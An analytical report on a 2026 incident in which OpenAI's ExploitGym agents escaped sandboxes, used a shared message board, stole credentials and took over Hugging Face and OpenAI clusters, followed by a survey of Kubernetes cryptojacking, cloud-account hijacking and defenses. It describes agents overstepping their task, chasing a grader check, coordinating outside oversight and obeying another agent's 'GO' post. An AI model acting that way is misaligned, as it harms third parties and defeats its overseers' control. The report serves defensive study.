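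The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to find out the most its models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI sells, also took part.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct connection to the internet. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for this service. In May, agents in training runs began using the service as a message board by leaving files there for one another. In the first message, an agent asked whether any other agent had a missing file. The agent didn't have to break in to post it, because the shared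 credential allowed agents to write files. Over the following weeks, agents also found flaws in the package service that gave them a route to the internet and administrator rights over the service.

Heavy agent traffic crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC), an agent reached the internet again, and agents soon had a new message board. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The agents combined credentials like these with flaws in Hugging Face's software. At 16:07 on July 11, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server.

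### Inside Hugging Face's clusters

That server was one of many workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and its programs ran in a Kubernetes pod with a service account. On one compromised worker, an agent used the service account to read a stored credential for a connector in the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the connector was a shared identity that wrongly had full rights, and it gave the agent cluster-admin rights on several clusters at 22:43 that evening. OpenAI says this happened around midnight and that the agent could see a list of about 54 Kubernetes destinations.

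OpenAI's report is a little unclear about how far these rights went. In one passage, OpenAI calls them "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access", which is an odd combination because an administrator can normally change things as well as read them. Elsewhere, it describes administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters.

Early on July 12, an agent created a privileged pod in a connected cluster. Kubernetes normally isolates the programs in a pod from the machine they run on, but a privileged pod removes much of that isolation. This one had access to the machine's network, processes and files. Shortly afterwards, an agent in another test run created a pod in a second connected cluster. OpenAI concluded that its agents had been able to modify Hugging Face's compute infrastructure. The agents had gone from one worker pod to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

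By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of the dataset workers, taken full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counts 17,613 logged actions over five days. According to noze's daily figures, 7,677 of them, or 44%, took place on Saturday, July 11, when the agents moved into the clusters.

### OpenAI's own cluster on July 19

The agents' activity inside OpenAI's network was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and did not contribute to it. On July 19, agents in one sandbox gained full control of the machine underneath it and moved on to connected systems. In another test run that day, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to make themselves administrators of the service, as the earlier agents had done. They did not need to repeat the original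 break-in because nobody had yet found and revoked what the earlier agents had stolen.

OpenAI does not fully explain how these two efforts were related, but they ended with agents holding cluster-admin on the Kubernetes service that OpenAI rents from a cloud provider. The agents created privileged pods there and obtained credentials for the company's cloud identity system and secret store. They used these credentials to set up public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. Public load balancers accept connections from the internet, so these may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to outsiders.

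A cluster's roles and quotas do not apply to the load balancers, so anyone who runs agents on a cluster also needs limits on the cloud account. The cluster's administrators may not be the people who set those limits.

### Control over compute, without a seizure of GPUs

OpenAI does not mention the agents acquiring GPUs or renting extra machines. The resources it does list are pods, storage volumes and load balancers, which add little processing power by themselves. Neither company says how much capacity the compromised clusters had. Agents with full administrative rights could have taken whatever GPUs the clusters contained. The agents controlled systems that allocate compute, but no one has reported that they used this control to get more compute.

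The agents did make some use of other people's computers. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study of the traces that the agents left in public, describes how they turned Hugging Face's workers into reusable infrastructure. On May 26, in an unrelated research workload, an agent used a Hugging Face token exposed online to launch a small web application on Hugging Face's hosting service. This is the closest thing in OpenAI's report to an agent acquiring compute. The application ran on Hugging Face's hardware under a stranger's name, but the agent launched it to serve as a relay to the internet, which takes hardly any processing power.

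The agents were trying to get answers to the tasks in ExploitGym. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed the most reasoning were the most likely to join the board.

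Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. But some had read the test's public paper and code, and believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent days trying to satisfy that check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that this did not improve the agents' scores, because its version of the grader did not include the check.

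This incident is better evidence of resource-seeking than the ROME case, where nobody has shown what the mining was for. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, credentials and information because these might help the group. In reasoning OpenAI published, one agent remarked that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, and the agents' messages and actions fit that description. However, they sought access rather than computing power.

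Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Another doubted that attacking Hugging Face was within its task and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead, although no person had authorized anything and the other agent had no more authority than it did.

### Credentials that widened the agents' access

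Many workloads shared the package service's credential, which was convenient because every sandbox needed packages. But sharing it let agents that were supposed to work alone write in the same place, and a log entry that shows only a shared credential does not identify the workload that used it. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads. This closed one route to administrator rights, but the rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a credential, and agents used those to set up their second message board.

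The board made every later leak worse because when an agent posted a working credential, agents in other test runs could use it without having broken into anything. One GPT-5.6 agent found a Hugging Face production credential on the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Stopping this kind of access therefore required cancelling the stolen credential as well as shutting down the sandbox of the agent that stole it. On July 13, the agents held production credentials from Hugging Face's clusters, private network, code repositories and messaging platform.

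At Hugging Face, the agents needed two overly broad permissions to move from one worker to several clusters. The worker's service account could read the connector's credential, and the connector had full rights. Narrowing either permission would have blocked this particular path. Giving the connector a separate identity in each cluster would also have prevented a credential stolen in one cluster from working in the others. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that once the agents could run code, they advanced mostly by using exposed service credentials, and that the remedies are long-established practices such as least privilege and short-lived credentials.

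The best support for that view is a case where Kubernetes denied some of an agent's requests. A GPT-5.6 agent got into a different Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials belonging to the underlying machine. The control plane accepted them as genuine, and the agent could read the records of that machine and its pod. When it requested wider listings and the cluster's stored secrets, Kubernetes refused. This agent had run code on the same kind of server as the one that reached the connector, but the outcomes differed because administrators had given the two identities different permissions. The refusal contained only this agent and did not slow the others, which were trying other identities.

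OpenAI's network controls were also only partly successful. On July 9, they blocked an agent with full control of its sandbox's host machine from connecting directly to the internet. The agent then went through the package service, which OpenAI had allowed to make outside connections. Modal, a cloud company, fared better. An agent took over an application that a Modal customer had left open to the public, but Modal says the isolation between its customers held.

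### Missed warnings and the response on July 19

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before it reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected network probing from the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run, perhaps partly because hacking-like behavior seemed normal in a hacking test. Since they already knew the source and much of the explanation, better detection alone would not have changed the outcome.

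The July outage set off a second alert. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders of the response did not recognize why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. They treated the episode as a flaw to repair, and the tests resumed two days later.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the system with linking the signals that exposed the attack, but techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face then tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained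 real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. Hugging Face says this work would usually take days.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the discovery.

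| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related calls |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine in the Kubernetes cluster |
| 16:35 | An agent creates a privileged pod |
| 17:34 | Agents solve an ExploitGym challenge by the intended kind of method |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

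The alert came more than four and a half hours before the privileged pod and five and a half hours before the first shutdowns. An immediate pause at 12:03 would have prevented every event below the first row of the table. OpenAI does not explain what happened in between. However, responders had to work out what the calls meant, and at first nothing connected the calls to Hugging Face.

The secrets that agents read that afternoon included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that agents tampered with the tool, but an agent with such credentials might be able to. At 17:11, before the shutdowns began, agent-created pods and volumes were deleted from the cluster. OpenAI's timeline records the deletion and cleanup but not who carried them out. If the agents did, a responder who listed only running pods would have missed the deleted ones and needed the cluster's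 past records to find them.

In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories in the package service that had carried messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and this led the companies to realize they might be investigating the same incident.

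### Repairs, and what better monitoring might have caught

Some of the repairs close the routes the agents took. OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, which separate a program from its host more firmly than containers do. Two independent layers of network controls surround those machines, and OpenAI has added restrictions to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. It also blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. Such a block is most useful outside the cluster, where an agent with cluster-admin can't change it, but OpenAI does not say where it enforces the block.

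Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and introduced stricter admission controls. It has not published the new rules. A rule against privileged pods would be an obvious choice, since a quota would not distinguish them from other pods. Such a rule helps most before an agent becomes cluster-admin, because the agent may then be able to change it. Hugging Face also arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

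OpenAI has put much of its effort into monitoring its models' written reasoning. It already did this for many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not for the tests in this incident. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI studied this incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior, so the July logs are an easy test for them. A future group of agents might describe its plans in less obvious terms, or not describe them at all.

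A page is also useless unless someone acts on it, as the June 27 alert showed. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alarm is false. As described in August, the rule is part of the system that monitors reasoning, whereas the alerts on June 27 and July 19 came from conventional security tools. If the rule had covered both alerts, it would have called for a pause on June 27, because the responders had confirmed that the alert was real and only doubted that it was serious. On July 19, if someone had received the alert at once, the pause would have come by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI says it is also drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

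OpenAI is also training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources, such as the "GO" message. It found that agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. But hundreds of agents took part in July, and each could use what any other had found. Even a rare attempt could have given the whole group access, so network and permission controls would still have to block such attempts.

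OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. In late August, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the new safeguards.

### The outside review and the European response

The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster is the part of the incident most relevant to orchestration, but it has had the least outside scrutiny. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report gives its scope as June 26 to July 13, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July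 7 to 13. Either way, the period reviewed ended before July 19, and the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or repairs.

The account of the cluster-admin access, the pods and the load balancers therefore comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings, which is some reassurance but not an independent check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyze their training data. That access could help investigators explain why the agents behaved as they did. To check the July 19 account, they would also need records from the cluster and the cloud provider.

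In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations in a separate set of tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a press report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

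The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the EU's AI Act, but the act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

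## Cryptojacking of Kubernetes and GPU clusters

No one has reported that OpenAI's agents used the clusters they took over to get more computing power. Human intruders have done this since at least 2018, mostly for cryptojacking, which is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission. Mining software earns coins by performing calculations that help run a currency's network, so an intruder can make money from stolen computing power without finding someone to buy it.

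### Clusters that accepted requests from strangers

In February 2018, the security firm RedLock reported that intruders were mining cryptocurrency in the carmaker Tesla's cloud systems. PortSwigger's *Hackers infiltrated electric car giant’s cloud environment* quotes RedLock's finding that Tesla's Kubernetes console, a web page for managing the cluster, had no password. According to RedLock, the intruders were mining inside one of Tesla's pods. A pod also exposed credentials for Tesla's AWS environment, which held telemetry and other sensitive data.

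The intruders kept processor use low and their network traffic inconspicuous, according to Silicon Republic, so a simple utilization alert might have missed them. RedLock discovered the mining from outside and told Tesla, which quickly fixed the problem. Tesla said its initial investigation found no sign of harm to customer privacy or vehicle safety, according to *Hackers exploit Tesla's AWS servers to mine cryptocurrency* (Barker, 2018). A password on the console would have blocked this route, and keeping the AWS credentials out of the pod would have stopped any intruder who still got in from moving beyond the cluster. CircleID (2018) quotes RedLock describing similar intrusions at the insurer Aviva and the digital security company Gemalto.

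A cluster with no exposed console can still be open to strangers if its control plane accepts anonymous requests. CrowdStrike's *The Discovery of the First-Ever Dero Cryptojacking Campaign Targeting Kubernetes* (2023) describes intruders who searched the internet for such clusters on which to mine Dero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide its users' transactions. On each cluster, they created a DaemonSet, a Kubernetes object that places a pod on every machine, so a single accepted request could start mining on all of them.

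CrowdStrike recorded attempts on a honeypot, a decoy cluster used to watch attackers. It judged the campaign's scale by the more than 4,000 downloads of the miner's container image (the file a container starts from). The number of affected clusters was probably much lower, because each machine downloads its own copy and a restarted pod may download the image again. The intruders did not try to move from the clusters to other systems. CrowdStrike also saw a group that mined Monero, another privacy-focused currency, remove the Dero miners and install its own.

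In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz found a later version of the Dero campaign in a customer's cluster. Wiz's *Pause off my cluster* explains that Google's and Amazon's managed Kubernetes services accept anonymous requests by default, but the anonymous identity can do very little, such as reading the cluster's version number. In this cluster, the anonymous identity had extra permissions, which the intruders used to deploy miners. The fix is to remove those extra permissions.

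Wiz found five malicious workloads, several with names that resembled system components. They were spread across the namespaces Kubernetes uses for its own components, where a quota on a team's namespace would have had no effect. Some of the container images had more than 10,000 downloads. Wiz recommends keeping the control plane off the public internet and giving anonymous users no extra roles. Wiz's admission controller can also reject images from untrusted sources. If an intruder gets in anyway, the audit log, which records requests to the control plane and who made them, can show an anonymous user's first actions before the miner has used much capacity.

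### Machine learning platforms with GPUs

Machine learning platforms attract miners because they often control expensive hardware and let users submit jobs through a web page. Kubeflow, an open-source toolkit, runs machine learning jobs on Kubernetes. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (June 2020) reported a campaign that affected tens of clusters. The attackers found Kubeflow dashboards exposed to the internet and used them to deploy mining containers.

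*New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) reported a second campaign, a year after the first. Microsoft noticed it through a spike in pods running TensorFlow, a machine learning library, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says cryptomining attacks are targeting Kubernetes*. The pods appeared on many clusters at the same time, so Weizman concluded that the attackers had prepared a list of targets. He told The Hacker News (2021) that there was no evidence that the same people ran both campaigns.

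SecurityWeek notes that the attackers ran their miners in genuine TensorFlow images, one of which could use GPUs. This weakens the common defense of allowing only images from trusted sources, which Red Hat recommends partly because many earlier miners came ready-made in malicious images. A machine learning team would very likely have TensorFlow on its trusted list. Red Hat also recommends restricting who can create pods, but Kubeflow creates pods for its users, so anyone who can reach an open dashboard can create them through Kubeflow. *Security breach* (Vasconcelos, 2020) offers the more direct remedy of keeping the dashboard off the internet.

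Microsoft could see the spike because it monitors thousands of customers' clusters. The owner of one cluster would have seen a few extra TensorFlow pods, which are normal on a machine learning platform.

Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines, has a similar weakness on a larger scale. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign against Ray clusters whose job interface was reachable from the internet. The interface has no login, so anyone who could reach it could submit a job. Ray's maintainers consider this a design choice because they intend Ray for trusted networks and expect operators to isolate it. There is therefore no patch to install, and many operators have not isolated their clusters.

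Once inside, the attackers used Ray's ordinary scheduling features to run their software on every machine in the cluster. They looked for clusters with Nvidia A100 GPUs, which Lumelsky and Elbaz say rent for $3 to $4 an hour. Eight of them would rent for roughly $4,000 to $5,400 a week. Several criminal groups competed for the same machines, sometimes shutting down the owners' jobs as well as each other's miners.

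On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a process held 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Ray's record of the work it had assigned did not match what the hardware was doing, so an operator relying on the dashboard would have thought the GPUs were free. Measurements from the GPUs themselves would have been more useful.

Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo, a security company with some customers who use Ray, count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Some of these are honeypots, and an exposed server is not necessarily compromised. The size of the increase is also unclear. One caption gives a tenfold increase, but the article puts the earlier number at a few thousand, which would make the increase much larger.

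Removing the attackers' own infrastructure did little to stop them. The code-hosting site GitLab deleted their account on November 5, 2025, and by November 10 they were using GitHub instead. When their repository there went down a week later, they opened another the same day. Operators could have stopped these attacks more reliably by putting Ray's job interface behind a firewall.

### From one container to many machines

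In the Dero and Ray cases, the first open interface already controlled a whole cluster, but attackers who start with less access have to spread to other machines. Datadog Security Labs' *Threat Actors leverage Docker Swarm and Kubernetes to mine cryptocurrency at scale* (2024) describes a campaign that first targeted Docker, the software many organizations use to package and run containers. The attackers looked for Docker management interfaces that were open to the internet without a login. After installing a miner, their malware searched the local network for more Docker hosts and for Kubernetes machines that would accept commands directly.

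On those Kubernetes machines, the malware installed miners in containers that were already running. This bypassed admission checks and quotas, which apply when someone asks the control plane to create a pod. As with ROME, the miners used capacity that the owner had already allocated to something else. The machines' own management interfaces therefore also need authentication and network rules that block ordinary containers from reaching them.

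The attackers also had a tool that removed Docker hosts from their owners' Swarm, Docker's system for running a group of machines together, and enrolled them in the attackers' own Swarm. The attackers could then schedule work on the stolen machines, and the owner's scheduler no longer could. Datadog learned about this tool from an open folder on the attackers' server. The folder showed their methods but is poor evidence of how many machines they controlled. Other parts of the malware removed monitoring software and cleared logs, so an investigator would need records stored elsewhere.

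Attackers can also spread by using stolen service account tokens. Wiz's *Cryptojacking campaign targeting k8s clusters* (2026) reports that attackers compromised thousands of Linux machines between June 13 and 23, 2026, mainly in large managed Kubernetes clusters. They got in through known flaws in Argo Workflows, which runs sequences of jobs on Kubernetes, and in Gogs, which hosts code. They then used stolen tokens and privileged containers to reach more than 300 additional machines. Prompt software updates would have blocked the initial break-in. Narrower service account permissions and an admission rule against privileged pods would have made spreading harder. Hugging Face's clusters needed the same two measures a month later.

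### What the 2026 figures measure

Attackers' Kubernetes-related activity, including token theft, rose 282% in a year, according to *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments*, published in April 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. More than 78% of the activity targeted the IT sector. In 2025, 22% of cloud environments showed suspicious activity that might have been token theft.

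These numbers do not measure stolen compute. In one of Unit 42's two main cases, intruders at a cryptocurrency exchange used a developer's cloud session to place a malicious pod in the company's main cluster. The pod exposed the token of a service account with broad rights, which belonged to the exchange's software deployment system. The intruders then got into the exchange's financial systems and stole millions in cryptocurrency. They had full use of a production cluster, but its processors were probably the least valuable thing they could reach. In the other case, attackers exploited a flaw in widely used web software within days of its disclosure in December 2025. They used their access to mine cryptocurrency, install backdoors and steal credentials.

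CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which is broader still, reports a 171% increase in activity by financially motivated criminals who deliberately target cloud environments, in the reporting period from July 2025 to June 2026. This activity includes mining, credential theft, abuse of language models and attempts to steal digital money, whether or not Kubernetes was involved. CrowdStrike also widened its report this year to cover automated attacks, which complicates comparisons with earlier editions.

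CrowdStrike's detailed mining case began on January 8, 2026, when intruders started using a US technology company's cloud account with stolen credentials. They rented virtual machines in several regions, started container clusters and created machine learning notebooks. CrowdStrike does not say that the container service was Kubernetes, so this is mainly a case of account hijacking. The intruders sent several thousand launch requests at a pace that suggested automation. Many of the requests individually resembled normal administration, so CrowdStrike found the intruders by looking at the overall pattern. If the stolen credentials had lacked permission to launch machines, that would have prevented the mining or at least forced the intruders to find other credentials.

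The miners' wallet had collected 88.89 Monero, worth about $41,000, but some of it may have come from victims other than this company, since the miners' container image had more than a million downloads. A miner's earnings also don't equal the victim's cloud bill. CrowdStrike puts the potential cost of hijacked computing resources at $10,000 to more than $100,000.

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. They have a commercial reason to emphasize growth in attacks, and they see mostly their own customers and honeypots. Their technical descriptions are more dependable than their percentages, because other researchers can examine the same malware but not a company's private data. CrowdStrike and Wiz, for instance, independently documented closely related versions of the Dero miner.

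### An attacker's AI agent takes a Kubernetes credential

On May 29, 2026, an attacker used an AI agent to do what human intruders had done in the earlier cases. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes the intrusion, which the security company Sysdig observed. The attack began with a known flaw in marimo, software for writing and running Python code in a web page. The agent got into a container, broke out to the machine underneath, and found the service account token that Kubernetes had placed in the pod.

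The control plane accepted the token, and the service account's role allowed the agent to list and read secrets, the objects where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. The agent obtained credentials including database logins, AWS keys and a key for OpenAI's models. Clark writes that the agent read the cluster's entire store of secrets, but the documented request covered only one namespace. Even so, some of the credentials could unlock systems outside the cluster. Clark does not report any mining.

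The best evidence that the attacker used an AI agent is that the attacker's software followed an instruction planted in an error response, which a person would probably have ignored. Clark also points to the format of the commands and the way they adapted to earlier results. The format alone would be weaker evidence, since conventional scripts can also produce very regular commands. Clark names no victim, and the planted instruction suggests that the system was a decoy. If so, the case shows what the agent could do on a system with these weaknesses, but not how often real companies have all of them.

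Clark recommends short-lived tokens, narrower roles, and leaving tokens out of pods that don't need them. Short lifetimes would have helped least here, because the agent used the token during the same intrusion. The first agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig recorded, on May 10, took less than an hour, though that agent targeted AWS credentials and a database instead of Kubernetes. A role that could not read secrets would have worked however fast the agent moved. Leaving out the token is even simpler for a pod that never needs to contact the control plane.

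### How far this experience applies to AI agents

The defenses that would have kept out most of the miners do much less against an organization's own agent. Tesla's intruders needed a console without a password, and the Dero miners needed a control plane that gave permissions to anonymous users. An agent that runs training jobs already has a valid identity and some permissions. It may also reach internal systems that have no login because their operators trust everyone on the network. A company firewall would protect a Ray cluster from the outside attackers Lumelsky and Elbaz describe, but an agent inside the firewall could still submit jobs. To stop it, the operator would have to put the agent on a separate network or add a login.

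The controls that limit intruders after they get in apply to agents almost unchanged. Narrow token permissions and admission rules against privileged pods work the same way whether a person or an agent makes the request. The incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face support this, because the agents involved also advanced through service credentials and privileged pods. These controls can't prevent an agent from misusing capacity it already has, and the miners that Datadog found in existing containers posed the same problem.

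Experience with miners is least helpful for detection. Outside traffic revealed ROME's mining, but an agent that trains a model without permission may not need an outside connection, and it may use the same GPUs and software as the legitimate jobs beside it. The same is true of inference, which means running an already trained model. If a company rents GPUs to serve a chatbot, a few thousand extra model responses look much like its ordinary workload.

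The Kubeflow campaign used ordinary machine learning software and was detected only because the attackers started it on many clusters at once. An agent that takes extra GPUs in one cluster doesn't produce that pattern. Defenders can also recognize a repeated mining campaign by its wallet address or container image, but an agent might take compute only once, using code it wrote for that purpose.

Software that doesn't mine cryptocurrency can go unnoticed for a long time. Daily Security Review's *P2PInfect Botnet Infiltrates Kubernetes Clusters via Redis* reports that the security company Fortinet's research group found a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that had sat undetected in companies' Google Kubernetes clusters for at least six months without stealing data or launching attacks. A GPU training run is easier to notice than idle software, so an agent's unauthorized job would probably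 not stay hidden that long. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that published reports cover every kind of unauthorized use. Security companies have good tools for finding miners but would be less likely to report on anybody who used stolen GPUs to train a model.

An organization knows more about its own agent than about an intruder. It can give the agent a distinct identity, record its tool calls and compare its jobs with the task it received. The agent also might not try to hide. The miners disguised their workloads, while the DN42 agent introduced itself and explained what it wanted to do. These advantages depend on someone keeping the records and distinguishing the agent's activity from everything else. According to CrowdStrike's report, AI agents trigger security leads at 2.5 times the rate people do, but CrowdStrike (2026), in announcing the report, describes agent-triggered leads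 as growing 2.5 times as fast. A lead is only something to investigate, and a legitimate agent could generate many while exploring an unfamiliar cluster.

Miners earn more the longer they run, so a weekly review of workloads has a reasonable chance of catching one. But an agent might need eight GPUs for only one afternoon and delete its pods when the job finishes, leaving nothing running for the review to find.

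## Hijacked cloud accounts: unauthorized machines and model access

A thief with a working credential for a cloud account can request machines through the provider's ordinary interface, without needing an exposed dashboard or a flaw in the owner's software. The control plane grants whatever the credential's permissions allow. CrowdStrike's mining case from January 2026 worked this way, and an AI agent with a working credential starts from a similar position. Each request is correctly formed, so a defender has to look at which identity sent it, from where, how much compute it is for and how quickly requests arrive.

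### A mining campaign on AWS in 2025

On November 2, 2025, AWS's threat detection service, GuardDuty, began detecting a cryptomining campaign in customers' accounts. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* explains that the intruders used stolen credentials with nearly full administrative rights and did not exploit any flaw in AWS. AWS shared its findings with The Hacker News (2025) that December, shortly before publishing them.

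The intruders first checked each account's machine quota and tested their permissions. They had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. A budget alert would have come hours too late to prevent the launch.

The intruders used both EC2 and ECS, which is AWS's own system for running containers. They created dozens of ECS clusters, sometimes more than 50 in a single attack. In the example AWS published, they requested ten copies of a mining container with 16 vCPUs each. The same request on 50 clusters would total 8,000 vCPUs.

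On EC2, the intruders set up 14 groups of machines that AWS would enlarge automatically. Each group had a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999, for a total target of 280 and a theoretical maximum of almost 14,000. With the maximum that high, the account's quota became the only real limit. AWS has separate quotas for ordinary machines and for discounted ones that it can take back at short notice, and the intruders used both. The discounted machines they requested included GPU machines. When the groups could grow no further, the intruders launched more machines directly to use up the remaining quota.

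The attackers could therefore mine with spare quota that a customer had kept for growth. AWS does not report how many customers the campaign affected, what they lost or how long the miners ran.

GuardDuty detected unusual requests made with the stolen credentials from an unfamiliar network and location. It also detected the new machines contacting addresses associated with mining. Customers who had turned on monitoring inside their machines could also get an alert about the mining program itself. GuardDuty can combine such signals into one critical finding about a group of compromised machines, but AWS only launched that feature at its re:Invent conference, about a month after the campaign began.

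AWS's engineers recognized the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts, much as Microsoft noticed the Kubeflow miners across many clusters. AWS calls its detection highly effective, but it doesn't say how many attacks GuardDuty missed or how soon customers acted on the alerts. Some of the signals would be absent if the customer's own agent were responsible, because its requests would come from the usual network.

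Deleting the miners would not have ended the intrusion. The intruders had turned on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion, which can make an automated cleanup fail until someone turns the setting off. They had also created a user who could send email through the account, probably for phishing, and a small program that anyone on the internet could call. Responders therefore had to find everything the stolen identity had created, including other identities. They would have to do the same for an agent with permission to create users or roles, since those remain after the agent is shut down.

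### Quota increases before the machines appear

A quota limits an intruder only if the intruder can't raise it. Microsoft reported in 2023 that some intruders in its customers' cloud accounts had obtained higher quotas before deploying anything, in some cases up to a month earlier. They often wanted GPU machines, which mine cryptocurrency far faster than ordinary processors. Microsoft puts the compute fees at more than $300,000, though it isn't clear whether that figure is for one victim or several combined.

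An intruder who first raises an account's quota can then launch machines within the new limit without failing the quota check. The quota increase is therefore a better point to intervene than the launch, and in many organizations it also happens less often. Microsoft's incident responders treat quota increases as one of the first signals to look for, especially several in a short time or in regions the customer doesn't normally use.

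Cloud providers' own checks can also slow an intruder. Microsoft reviews requests for higher quotas, and some of these requests require a support ticket, which makes asking risky for an intruder. But the request comes from a real customer's account, so a reviewer may be unable to tell that the customer didn't send it. Microsoft does not report how many such requests it refused.

Intruders without permission to raise quotas used whatever the account already allowed, often until they had exhausted it in several regions. This is the best evidence in these reports that withholding the permission limits the damage, although Microsoft doesn't compare losses with and without it. A low quota can also expose an intruder, because the cloud records each refused launch. Microsoft saw users suddenly cause a series of failed deployments because the account had too little quota for several types of machine.

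In one case, an intruder deployed machines in one region after another and finished in three hours. The user accounts involved had never created machines before, and nobody had previously run a GPU in that environment. An organization could look for the same signs in an agent's requests if creating GPU machines isn't already the agent's job.

Microsoft's advice is to keep unused quota low and to watch for unexpected increases.

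### From rented machines to model access

Cloud providers also sell access to AI models. The customer sends text, and the provider runs the model on its own GPUs and charges for each token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. Anyone with a suitable credential can use the model at the customer's expense. Sysdig named this LLMjacking, by analogy with cryptojacking.

In one intrusion that Sysdig analyzed, the intruder used an AWS account to get machines and model access. The intruder found credentials in publicly readable storage and gained administrative rights in less than ten minutes. According to Techzine, the intruder tried to launch large GPU machines and eventually got one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Is Turning Cloud Break-Ins Into a Race Against the Clock* puts that machine's price at more than $32 an hour. The intruder also called several models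 through Bedrock, including Anthropic's Claude, after checking that the account wasn't logging model use.

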